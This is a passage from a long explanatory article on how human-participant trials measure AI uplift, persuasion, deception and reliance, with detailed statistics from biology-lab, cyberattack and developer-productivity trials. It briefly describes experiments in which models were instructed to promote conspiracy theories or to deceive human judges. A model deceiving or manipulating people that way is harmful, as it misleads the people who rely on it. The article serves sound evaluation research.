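# Human Participants in AI Safety Evaluation: Practical and Ethical Limits, and the Turn to Simulated People

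## Which AI safety questions need human participants?

AI safety evaluation tests AI systems for the harm they might do. Companies, governments and outside researchers all do this testing, usually on the model by itself. In a benchmark, testers give the model a fixed set of questions or tasks and score its answers, usually by computer. In red-teaming, people try to make the model misbehave, for example by coaxing dangerous instructions out of it. Both methods show testers what the model outputs, but not what happens to a person who reads that output or acts on it.

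Some safety questions depend on how people respond to a model's output or use it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) points out that manipulation succeeds only if a person changes their view, which no benchmark can detect. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song et al., 2026) makes a similar case about misuse, arguing that evaluators should focus less on whether a model ever produces dangerous content and more on how much additional harm a user could do with the model.

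Evaluators also cannot simply infer how well people will perform with a model's help from the model's own score. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people tried to spot lies with the help of an AI lie detector. The researchers scored accuracy as the chance of ranking a random lie as more suspicious than a random truth, so guessing earns 0.5. The detector alone scored 0.90, but people who saw its verdicts scored 0.76 because they overruled it too often when it was right. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found a similar pattern. Novices with a large language model (LLM) beat novices without one on most computer-based tasks, yet the model working alone often beat both groups.

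The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review with over 100 expert contributors, uses the term "evaluation gap" (quoted in Computer Weekly) for the difference between benchmark results and real-world usefulness or risk. According to the review, several developers have already added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

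### Uplift, persuasion, deception and trust

Four kinds of safety question need human participants. The first is uplift, the change in what people can do once they have access to an AI system. Researchers measure it by success, speed or quality on a task, often with novices, since one common worry is that AI will turn a harmless person into a capable attacker. They compare people who have AI with people who have only ordinary tools, mainly internet search, because an attacker without a chatbot would still have a search engine. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (2026), Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues had 157 people attempt practice cyberattacks, half with AI tools and half without. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a comparable trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory.

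Vaccaro and colleagues would add a third condition, the AI working alone, to show whether the person contributes anything beyond passing on the model's answers. They express uplift as a ratio:

U = (performance of people with AI) ÷ (performance of people without it)

The ratio compares the success rate with AI to the success rate without it, so a value of 1 means no change and a value of 5 means a fivefold gain. If nobody succeeds without AI but some people succeed with it, the ratio is infinite. This serves as an alarm because the system has made possible something that was out of reach. The ratio is easy to read, but it hides the starting point. A rise from 1% to 5% and a rise from 20% to 100% both give 5. One success among twenty assisted novices, against none among twenty others, gives an infinite ratio on almost no evidence. Researchers also cannot ask volunteers to build a weapon, so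 they use safe stand-in tasks, and someone must then argue that performance on these tasks predicts performance on the real one.

Persuasion is any influence that aims to change a belief or a behaviour. Akbulut and colleagues count manipulation as the harmful kind, which bypasses a person's reasoning instead of engaging it. Researchers usually recruit and pay adults online, and ask them to rate a claim from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation with the model. Choosing a comparison group takes more thought, because different groups answer different questions. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026), half the participants discussed a conspiracy theory with a chatbot, a quarter read static information, and a quarter chatted with the bot about something irrelevant. Comparing the first group with the irrelevant chat shows whether the arguments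 changed anyone's belief, beyond any effect of talking to a machine and answering the same question twice. Comparing it with the static text shows whether conversation adds anything to reading. In the manipulation experiments that Akbulut and colleagues ran with 10,101 people, the comparison group read information cards that also favoured one side. A null result there would have meant that the model was no more persuasive than the cards, not that it had no influence.

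Deception, in the same scheme, is manipulation that deliberately causes false beliefs. One way to study it is to measure how far people move towards a falsehood. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model instructed to argue either for or against it. They compared these two groups with each other and did not include an untreated group, because people in earlier studies who chatted about an unrelated topic barely changed their minds. Another way is to measure whether people notice the deception. In the game that *RogueAI* (2026) describes, a human judge questions two AI agents and must say which one has been instructed to deceive, so the judge's score can be compared with the 50% expected from guessing. But the judge knows that one agent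 is lying, and most chatbot users have no such warning, so a good score in the game would not show that those users are safe from deception.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) separates two things that everyday language often blurs: trust, which is an attitude, and reliance, which is what people do with the advice they get. Questionnaires measure trust, but reliance matters more for safety, in particular "appropriate reliance", which means accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. People over-rely when they accept incorrect advice and under-rely when they reject correct advice. To tell these apart, researchers need tasks with known answers. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) gave 240 people 16 decisions each and sorted the responses into four categories by whether the advice was correct and whether the person followed it. Counting only how often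 people agree with the AI would not measure appropriate reliance, because someone who accepts all the advice of a system that is right 90% of the time will also be right 90% of the time without judging any of it.

### The parts of a trial

Most of these studies are randomised controlled trials (RCTs). Suppose researchers want to know whether a chatbot helps beginners find a security flaw in a practice website. They recruit 200 beginners, and a computer randomly assigns 100 to a treatment group, which gets the chatbot and a search engine, and 100 to a control group, which gets only the search engine. Random assignment makes the comparison fair. If people chose their own group, the keener or more skilled ones might all pick the chatbot, and researchers couldn't tell whether any better results came from the chatbot or from the people using it.

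The outcome is what the researchers decided in advance to measure, here whether a participant finds the flaw within two hours. If 30 people succeed with the chatbot and 20 without it, the effect size is the difference, 10 percentage points (as a ratio, U = 1.5). The standard analysis counts everyone in the treatment group, including any who hardly opened the chatbot, so the 10 points describe the effect of being offered the chatbot, not of using it.

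A trial with another 200 beginners would produce a slightly different result. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true effect in 95% of repeated trials. Here it runs from about −2 to +22 points, so the data are compatible with the chatbot having no effect and with it doubling the success rate.

Statistical power is the chance that a trial detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. A trial normally counts as detecting an effect if its p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the chatbot had no effect, is below 0.05. If the chatbot raises success from 20% to 30%, a trial with 100 people per group has only about a 37% chance of detecting the increase. Reaching the conventional 80% would take nearly 300 people per group. Real trials are often smaller. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei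 and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers about 16 such studies and found a median of 110 participants per study, across all groups.

A finding of "no significant effect" in a small trial is weak evidence that AI gives no help. Aguirre and colleagues found mostly insignificant effects, but their estimate for novices on the easiest practice attack was a gain of 18 percentage points.

Methodologists disagree about which error to guard against. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 guidelines, recommends a p-value below 0.005 for new claims, because false positives in a young field set bad precedents. Vaccaro and colleagues think that missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm, so they keep the threshold at 0.05 and ask for 95% power. In the invented trial, moving to the stricter threshold would cut the chance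 of detecting the chatbot's effect from 37% to about 12%. Combining that threshold with 95% power would take about 740 people per group, which few teams can afford. Where a trial is supposed to show that a model is safe, the upper end of the confidence interval is more useful to a decision-maker than either threshold.

### Internal, external and construct validity

Internal validity is how far a result shows cause and effect among the people and conditions in the study. The typical threat to it in AI research is contamination, when members of the control group use AI that they were meant to do without. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed said that control patients in medical trials can rarely get the trial drug, whereas anyone can open a chatbot. If half the control group in the invented trial secretly used AI and gained as much from it as the group given AI, the control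 group's success rate would rise from 20% to 25%, and the measured effect would halve.

External validity is how far a study's results hold for other people, settings and times. Researchers cannot recruit terrorists or criminal hackers, so they study a proxy population, such as students or security professionals, whose motives and persistence may differ greatly from an attacker's.

Construct validity is how far a study measures the thing it claims to measure. User ratings can be a poor measure of a language model's quality. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) found practically no relation, on one standard questionnaire, between how well a model had performed and how people's ratings of it changed (a coefficient of −0.01, where 0 means no relation). The ratings reflected what users had expected, so a company that used them to judge quality would mostly be measuring the effect of its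 own marketing.

A study's strength in one respect does not make up for weakness in another, and improving one often makes another worse. For example, a short, supervised session keeps the control group away from AI but looks little like real use, while a realistic project that runs for weeks gives that group plenty of time to cheat by using AI.

### Ethics boards, crowdworkers and simulated participants

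An ethics board, called an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States, is a committee that reviews research on people before it starts. If a study misleads its participants, the board normally expects researchers to debrief them afterwards by explaining what they did and why. Costello and colleagues went further and gave the people whom the model had misled a second conversation, in which the model corrected its false claims.

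Crowdworkers are people who complete short tasks or studies for pay through online platforms such as Prolific or Amazon Mechanical Turk. They make large persuasion experiments affordable, but they tend to be more familiar with technology and experiments than the people researchers want to draw conclusions about.

A simulated participant is a language model that researchers prompt or train to respond as a human participant or user would. It is cheap and quick, and researchers can expose it to conversations that would be wrong to try on a person. Paskov and colleagues think simulated participants can help researchers test a study design before running it with people, to complement human research rather than replace it.

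### Why "uplift study" is a loose label

People in AI policy usually call a trial of AI assistance a "human uplift study". The name implies that AI improves performance, which it may not. The UK government's AI Safety Institute (2024), since renamed the AI Security Institute, warned that language models are often wrong and might leave a novice less capable. Paskov and colleagues call the term a misnomer for this reason, but keep it because the field has settled on it.

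Organisations also use "uplift" to mean different things, as *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* shows. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, have used it for any gain in human performance from AI. The AI Safety Institute tied it to bad actors carrying out harmful tasks. Anthropic has used it mainly in connection with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, without defining a method. OpenAI has used it for the improvement from one model version to the next, which does not involve human performance. The AI Security Institute runs randomised trials on how much AI raises productivity in ordinary, harmless work tasks, and many people would call those uplift studies too.

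A study with the label may also lack a control group. In its first cybersecurity work, the AI Safety Institute concluded that language models might make novices more capable at a limited number of tasks. It relied on the judgement of security experts and had no measurements of people working without a model.

The guidelines recommend dropping the label and describing the study as a randomised trial that estimates the effect of a named AI system on a named outcome, for a stated population, compared with a stated alternative. A report of the result should add the size of the effect, its confidence interval and the period of the study. Nobody has yet checked whether following all 33 guidelines produces better research, but this wording is easy to adopt. For example, "an uplift study found limited uplift" makes the trial by Aguirre and colleagues sound like a finding about hackers and AI in general.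 A fuller description is that the trial estimated that access to leading 2025 models raised novices' completion of the easiest of three practice attacks by 18 percentage points, compared with novices who had no AI, between September 2025 and January 2026. Readers can then see that the estimate doesn't cover newer models, harder attacks or people with worse intentions.

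## What have trials shown about AI help with risky laboratory work?

A chatbot could help a novice make a biological weapon only if the model knew enough and the novice could turn its answers into working laboratory results. Early studies with people tested only planning and involved no laboratory work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, describes two. In an OpenAI evaluation with 100 participants, GPT-4 gave at most a mild, non-significant gain in accuracy over the internet. A RAND exercise found no significant difference between attack plans drafted with and without a language model.

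Laboratory work also takes tacit knowledge, meaning skills that people learn by practice and struggle to put into words, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. To find out whether a chatbot can make up for missing practice, researchers have to observe beginners working in a laboratory.

### The Active Site trial

Active Site, an American research nonprofit, ran a trial of AI help with laboratory work in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports the results, which appeared in February 2026, when the trial was the largest public one of its kind. Most of the 153 participants were undergraduates. Half came from biological sciences, but none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Everyone took a four-hour course in using language models, and then an independent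 statistician randomly assigned 77 people to an AI group and 76 to an internet group.

Both groups could use search engines, online textbooks and videos. The AI group also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety filters that screen for dangerous biology questions. Over eight weeks, participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and worked alone on five tasks. Three "core" tasks used low-risk materials to simulate the main stages of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The team told participants what to achieve and gave them a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions, so they had to work out which procedure to follow and which supplies to request.

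The participants knew whether they had a chatbot, but the people assessing their work did not. Each sample carried a code, two couriers who had no part in the scoring collected the samples, and the team mixed samples from both groups before testing them.

The preregistered main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so, as did five of the 76 without it, so U, the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it, was 0.79.

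| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring out liquids (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material | 10% | 7% |
| **All three core tasks** | **5.2%** | **6.6%** |

The result is fragile because it rests on only nine successes. One more finisher with AI and one fewer without would have made the completion rates 6.5% and 5.3%, respectively. Active Site acknowledges in its plain-language account of the trial, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, that one or two lucky participants could swing the comparison.

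The strongest sign of AI help on any single task came from cell culture, the work of growing cells and keeping them alive. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group (p = 0.059), and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner and in fewer attempts. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the success rates were 79.7% and 62.5% (p = 0.025), though this second p-value should not be relied on.

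Some participants stopped coming after random assignment, so those who kept coming may differ between the groups. The team also tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of tests, and it used one-sided tests, which check only for improvement. Two-sided tests, which also check whether AI worsened performance, would roughly double the p-values.

Pass-or-fail scores ignore people who got most of the way, so the team also split four of the tasks into 22 steps. The AI group was ahead at 21 of them, but this is weaker evidence than it would be if the steps were independent. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four, so an early lead carries forward. In a statistical model of how far each person got, the probability that AI helped was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

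The team also pooled all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which combines a weak starting assumption with the data. Success at a typical task of this kind was an estimated 1.4 times as likely with AI, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the model's assumptions hold, the true ratio has a 95% chance of lying in that range. For completing all three core tasks, the estimated ratio was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. That is higher than the raw 0.79 because the model also uses the results of each separate task. The team had not planned this analysis in advance. A modest benefit is the most likely reading of both estimates, but both intervals also include a modest harm.

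### What the benchmarks had led experts to expect

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions from the experts' own specialties. Luca Righetti, a co-author of the trial, recalls this in a post for METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems. Scores like that raised expectations. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the trial's main result: 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median forecast was 12% success with the internet and 27% with AI. Virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%, and superforecasters came closest, at 8% and 16%.

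So the forecasters overestimated the novices as well as the AI. They expected AI to bring a rise from 12% to 27%, a gain of 15 percentage points. The data count against a gain that large, since a standard 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 9 points in the internet group's favour to about 6 in the AI group's. But the data are compatible with the forecast ratio, because 27% is 2.25 times 12% and the trial's confidence interval for U runs from 0.24 to 2.62.

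Strong benchmark scores may not have carried over into the laboratory because experts write the benchmark questions in technical language and include the relevant details, while a beginner may not know what to ask or which answer to distrust. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph can help a model diagnose a failed experiment. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. Between the second and eighth weeks, people without AI grew more convinced that it would have helped them, while people who had it became less impressed.

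Developers are trying to make benchmarks more like everyday laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces 100 tasks on interpreting raw data from routine experiments, because tests built on figures from scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of ordinary results. These tasks should narrow part of the gap, but they still test only the AI agent, without a beginner using it.

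The forecasters reacted cautiously to the trial. Parry and colleagues had also asked them for the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. Of the 65 who answered again after seeing the result, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A small revision seems about right, given how little the trial could rule out.

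### How large an effect could the trial have missed?

Based on pilot simulations, Active Site expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. It recruited enough people to detect a gap that wide, which takes about 75 per group for a 90% chance. But the tasks turned out to be much harder than the pilots had suggested.

The cost of that error shows up in a standard approximation for the number of people needed in each group:

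n ≈ (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the success rate without AI and p₂ the rate with it. The 1.645 comes from the one-sided 5% test and the 0.842 from the conventional 80% power, so the squared term is 6.18. If AI doubled success from the observed 6.6% to 13.2%, the bracket would be 0.0616 + 0.1146 = 0.1762 and the squared difference 0.00436. The formula then gives about 250 people per group, more than three times as many as the trial had. The exact test the team used for its small counts would need somewhat more.

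For a doubling of the success rate, the formula simplifies to n ≈ 18.5/p₁ − 31, so a trial needs more people when success is rarer. Detecting a doubling takes about 68 people per group if 18.8% succeed without AI, but about 1,800 per group if only 1% do.

This agrees with the team's own calculation that, given the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. The chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, which would raise the rate to about 17%, was 73%.

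Whether that matters depends on the decision. It matters little for judging whether a typical novice with a mid-2025 chatbot could complete this work in eight weeks, because the answer is almost certainly no. But biosecurity planners worry about rare successes among many attempts, so the ratio matters to them. If 1,000 people like these novices tried, about 66 would succeed with the internet alone. If that rate is exact, the confidence interval for U allows anything from 16 to about 170 successes with AI.

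A trial can get around this problem by measuring a more common outcome. More than half of the internet group succeeded at cell culture. With a baseline of 55%, 76 people per group give 80% power to detect a rise to about 74%, an increase of only 1.35-fold. However, this measure has weaker construct validity, because keeping cells alive is much further from making a dangerous virus than completing the whole chain is.

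### What the notebooks revealed

Some readers took the null result as proof that hands-on skill is the real barrier. Others thought the mid-2025 models were just not good enough. The disagreement matters in practice because a better model can give better advice but will not improve anyone's manual dexterity.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) went back to the trial's records to answer that question. Their team, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and RAND, concentrated on the DNA task, the only one at which the AI group did worse. Before starting bench work, participants had to choose the right components from a supplied set and a suitable way of joining them. A person can make both choices entirely at a computer, where one would expect a language model to be most useful.

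The original scoring counted a request for supplies as correct if it included the right components, even when the person had also asked for several wrong ones. By that measure, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested supplies made a correct request. Only 12 completed the task, which suggested that the other 44 had known what to do but failed at the physical work. The laboratory notebooks recorded what people went on to use. In their last attempt, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination, and four more had the right components but the wrong method. That left 29 people whose attempt could have worked, including the 12 who succeeded. The success rate for the physical work was therefore as high as 41%, compared with the 21% implied by the original figures.

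The notebooks alone cannot show whether a chatbot recommended a wrong choice, but Rodriguez and colleagues found in the transcripts that the models frequently gave incorrect advice. Hands-on skill still mattered, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable approach failed anyway. The 41% success rate in this group may overstate how well novices in general would do with a workable approach, if the people who chose correctly were also more careful at the bench. The reanalysis does rule out the explanation that the AI supplied the knowledge and participants failed only because they lacked hands-on skill.

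Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written prompts much better, which makes the 2025 result a poor guide to current models. Before the reanalysis appeared, forecasters in Parry and colleagues' study had predicted that 7% of the AI group would succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, rising to 11% by 2030. Those forecasts look low if bad advice was a large part of the problem, but only another trial can show how much the improvement in models helps people do the laboratory work.

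Active Site could discover all this only because it had saved chat logs, search histories and notebooks as well as scores. The notebooks overturned a conclusion that the supply requests had seemed to support. Future trials should record what people asked, what the model answered and what they then did, because a gap in any of these records can lead researchers to blame the wrong cause. Reading the records is slow, and Righetti lists finding the wrong advice in hundreds of pages among the problems that such trials still have to solve. But the records stay useful after the models are obsolete. Researchers can put a novice's real question from 2025 to a newer model and check the answer, although this won't show how the novice would have acted on it.

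### Larger gains at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports that novices gained far more from AI on tasks done on a computer ("in silico"). They worked on eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity, spending up to 13 hours on the longest, and were 4.16 times as accurate with language models as with the internet alone (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores.

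The comparison with experts is less impressive than it sounds because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use AI. There were also few novices. Ten people without a science background answered the written questions, alternating between working with and without AI. Another 47, with scientific training and some programming experience, worked on the coding problems, usually one each. Alternating let each person serve as their own comparison, but ten people provide only weak evidence about novices in general. The researchers also could not rule out contamination, but that would normally have made the measured gain too small.

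Much of the gain behind the 4.16 figure could come from novices copying the model's answers without learning any new skill. On a multiple-choice test, someone who does this gets the model's score, and the models working alone often did better than the novices using them. Copying would still help an attacker who needs only the answer, but it helps less in a laboratory, where somebody has to put the answer into practice.

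*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* concludes from the two studies that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. That is plausible, but the studies differ in their participants, tasks, time limits and outcome measures (accuracy in one, completion in the other). The results within the Active Site trial also only partly fit this conclusion. AI seemed to help most with cell culture, which biologists traditionally learn from a mentor, and many people in the AI group made mistakes in the part of the DNA task that they could do on a computer. The model's reliability on a particular problem may matter more than whether the problem is digital or physical.

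The UK's AI Security Institute has reported more worrying laboratory findings. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, the institute found that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible procedure for recreating a virus, compared with the internet alone. Writing a procedure is still part of planning rather than laboratory work. The institute's internal studies also found that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they have a language model. Their success doesn't by itself show that the model helped, because people can also succeed without one. Five of the nine people who completed Active Site's core tasks had no AI.

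### The Los Alamos pilot

Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) ran a much smaller trial, described in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*. They recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico who had no laboratory experience in biology and gave them a common three-day procedure with harmless bacteria. Five people could use OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five had only the internet. On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI completed the procedure, compared with one of the five without it.

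If AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to it would occur by chance about one time in four. Experts also stepped in when participants in either group got stuck, so the success rates do not show what people could do without expert help. The totals after a second attempt are even less useful, because the paper reports three successes out of five for the internet group but describes only two, one on the first attempt and one on the second.

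The observations are more informative than the counts. In preparatory sessions, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, and it kept telling them to press a red button that the equipment didn't have. The o1 model seemed to avoid this problem, but some people complained that its long answers slowed them down.

From this experience, Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that uplift studies should stop aiming for statistical power. They argue that people and settings vary too much, so researchers should instead record in detail what happens at each stage. They also want tasks that almost nobody can complete without AI, since a task that most of the control group can do leaves no room for improvement. The Active Site trial shows the risk of using such hard tasks. They make a large effect easy to see, but if AI helps only moderately, nearly everyone in both groups fails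 and researchers learn little from the final score. The Los Alamos team's remedy is to divide the procedure into segments and let people attempt each one even if they failed the one before.

Their case for detailed records is strong, and the Active Site notebooks support it. Giving up on statistical power is harder to defend. The notebooks could show where 31 people went wrong, but a study needs a large enough comparison group to show whether AI made anyone more likely to succeed.

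## Why is it hard to recruit the right people and keep a group without AI?

A comparison group is useful only if its members resemble the people whose behaviour matters and actually work without AI. Researchers are finding both conditions harder to meet. In July and August 2025, Paskov and colleagues interviewed practitioners about this in a project led from RAND. Of the 53 experts they approached, 16 agreed to an interview, and only one of those worked for an AI company. The interviews are therefore useful for identifying problems but unreliable for estimating how common they are, especially inside AI companies.

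The studies they discussed ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, and only three had more than 1,000. Seven looked at whether AI could help an attacker do serious harm. Most teams recruited whoever they could reach through partner organisations, social media or direct invitations.

### Students in place of attackers

Researchers cannot recruit attackers, so they rely on stand-ins such as students and security professionals, who can make the results misleading in either direction. If a student gives up on tedious work that a determined attacker would continue for months, the trial understates the danger. Security professionals know more than many criminals, so they may succeed without AI, which leaves the model less to add, or they may get more out of the model because they recognise its mistakes.

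Participants' persistence can change how much AI appears to help. Suppose each attempt at a task succeeds 2% of the time without AI and 4% of the time with it. Among people who try once, AI doubles the success rate, a gain of 2 percentage points. Among people who try 50 times, about 64% succeed without AI and 87% with it, so the ratio falls to 1.4 but the gain rises to 23 points. A trial with impatient volunteers would therefore get both the ratio and the gain wrong for a patient attacker, even if the volunteers were equally skilled.

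Some people can be recruited but are too expensive. One interviewee who wanted to know how AI affects legal work settled for law students instead of practising lawyers for this reason. Other teams choose a more uniform group that is more likely to stay to the end. This reduces noise in the data, but the results apply to a narrower set of people.

### Skill with AI

How much a model helps also depends on how well people use it. The interviewee from an AI company expected someone who had never used generative AI to gain little from it, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning. Suppose a model adds 20 percentage points to the success rate of practised users on a task and 5 points to that of beginners. The expected gain in a trial would be 8 points if one participant in five were practised, and 17 points if four in five were.

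In a small trial, AI skill can also be a confounder, meaning a difference between the groups, other than access to AI, that affects the outcome. Random assignment balances skill only on average. If 20 of 40 participants are practised users, there is an 11% chance that one of the two groups of 20 gets at least 13 of them. If that is the AI group, the model will look more helpful than it is for the participants as a whole.

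Researchers can prevent this by sorting participants by experience before assigning them, so that each group gets 10 practised users. The interviewees also suggested screening recruits for skill, training everyone at the start and adjusting for skill in the analysis. Training gives people a fair chance to use the model well, but the study then measures how trained users perform.

These measures can't stop users from getting better at using AI after the trial ends. One interviewee complained that people confuse how well users perform with AI now and how well they would perform a few years after a model's release, once they had learned to use it. A trial measures current performance, but a company deciding whether to release a model often needs to know how well users will perform later.

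### METR's first developer trial

Software developers are legal to recruit and easy to find, but they have become very attached to AI. METR's two trials with them show how participants' reluctance to work without AI affects a study.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) describes the first trial, which ran from February to June 2025. Sixteen developers worked on large open-source projects (software whose code is public) to which they had contributed for an average of five years. They listed real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. Developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without.

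Every developer worked both with and without AI, so differences in ability between people could not easily distort the comparison, and a trial with only 16 people was feasible. It was still expensive, because METR paid $150 an hour and the 246 tasks averaged two hours each, which comes to about $74,000.

Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had forecast that AI would save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%. Economists and machine-learning experts had predicted savings of 39% and 38%, respectively. If people can misjudge even the direction of the effect on their own work, asking them how much AI helps is a poor substitute for a comparison group.

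Lack of skill with the tools doesn't seem to be the main reason for the slowdown. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor, the AI code editor that METR provided, before. But those who had were slowed down by a similar amount, and Becker and colleagues saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. They found more support for other explanations, including the developers' deep knowledge of their own projects, which left the AI less to contribute.

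The finding may not carry over to other developers. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, assumes that effects vary between groups as much as in medical and economic trials. On that assumption, repeats of the trial could plausibly find anything from a 55% decrease in task time to a 193% increase. The estimated probability that AI slows developers on average was between 66% and 79%. So the trial is decent evidence about 16 experts working on familiar code in early 2025, but weak evidence about programmers in general.

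### The follow-up and the missing tasks

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 projects. With AI, tasks took an estimated 18% less time for the returning developers (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less time for the new ones (from 15% less to 9% more).

METR (2026) considers these data an "unreliable signal" of how much AI now helps. More developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber.

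An invented example shows how much this can distort a trial's result. A developer has ten tasks that each take four hours by hand. With AI, six of them take 4.4 hours each and the other four take one hour each. The table shows what a trial would find, on average, if the developer withheld some of the four tasks that AI speeds up.

| Tasks submitted | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Measured change in time |
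|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 40 | 30.4 | 24% less |
| Eight (two withheld) | 32 | 28.4 | 11% less |
| Six (four withheld) | 24 | 26.4 | 10% more |

In the last row, AI appears to slow the developer down in the trial, although it saves almost a quarter of the time across all ten tasks. Random assignment can't fix this because it makes the comparison fair only among the tasks that developers submit. Recruiting more developers who behave the same way would only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong estimate.

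Researchers can also lose data after they assign tasks. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. It also became harder to measure how long a task took, because developers would do unrelated work while an AI agent was running.

METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound on how much AI speeds these developers up. That seems right, since the people and tasks that dropped out were mostly those that developers expected AI to help most. But the first trial showed how unreliable such expectations can be, so we can't tell from them how much larger the true effect is. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably drove some developers away. Some of the change between the two trials may therefore reflect who was willing to work for less, and METR could win some people back by paying more.

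If each developer were assigned to use AI for every task or for none, they would have much less reason to hold back particular tasks. But METR expects that even more people would refuse to join, since they might have to give up AI completely. The results would also be less precise, because the study could no longer compare the same developer's work with and without AI.

### Do people who have given up AI for a study count as people without AI?

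*Cyborg evals (2026)*, a LessWrong post, argues that engineers who are used to AI may now be slower without it than they were before they had it. In its example, a task that took an engineer eight hours in 2024 takes 20 hours without AI in 2026. If that happens, a trial will overstate how much faster AI has made engineers since 2024. Withheld tasks make a trial understate the effect, and nobody knows how far the two biases offset each other.

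Whether this counts as a bias depends on the question. A study of what a company would lose if its AI tools failed tomorrow should use today's engineers, lost skills included, while a study of how much AI has accelerated software work since 2022 needs people with the skills engineers had then. Engineers who have never used AI are rare, and their work habits are no longer typical. A commenter suggested recruiting competitive programmers, who still practise without AI, but contest puzzles differ from professional work and rarely take more than a few hours.

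### Contamination

People who agree to work without AI may use it anyway. Paskov and colleagues distinguish this contamination from spillover, in which AI affects the control group indirectly, for example when a classmate passes on a chatbot's advice. Both make the groups more alike.

The effect of contamination is easy to derive. Let p₁ be the success rate without AI, p₂ the success rate with it, and c the share of the control group that secretly uses AI. If those people gain as much from AI as the treatment group does, then:

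control group's success rate = (1 − c)p₁ + cp₂

measured difference = p₂ − [(1 − c)p₁ + cp₂] = (1 − c)(p₂ − p₁)

So the trial measures only a fraction 1 − c of the true difference. The number of participants needed for a given statistical power is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the measured difference, so it grows by a factor of 1/(1 − c)².

| Share of control group using AI | Share of true difference measured | Participants needed |
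|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 1.1 times as many |
| 10% | 90% | 1.2 times as many |
| 20% | 80% | 1.6 times as many |
| 30% | 70% | 2.0 times as many |
| 50% | 50% | 4.0 times as many |

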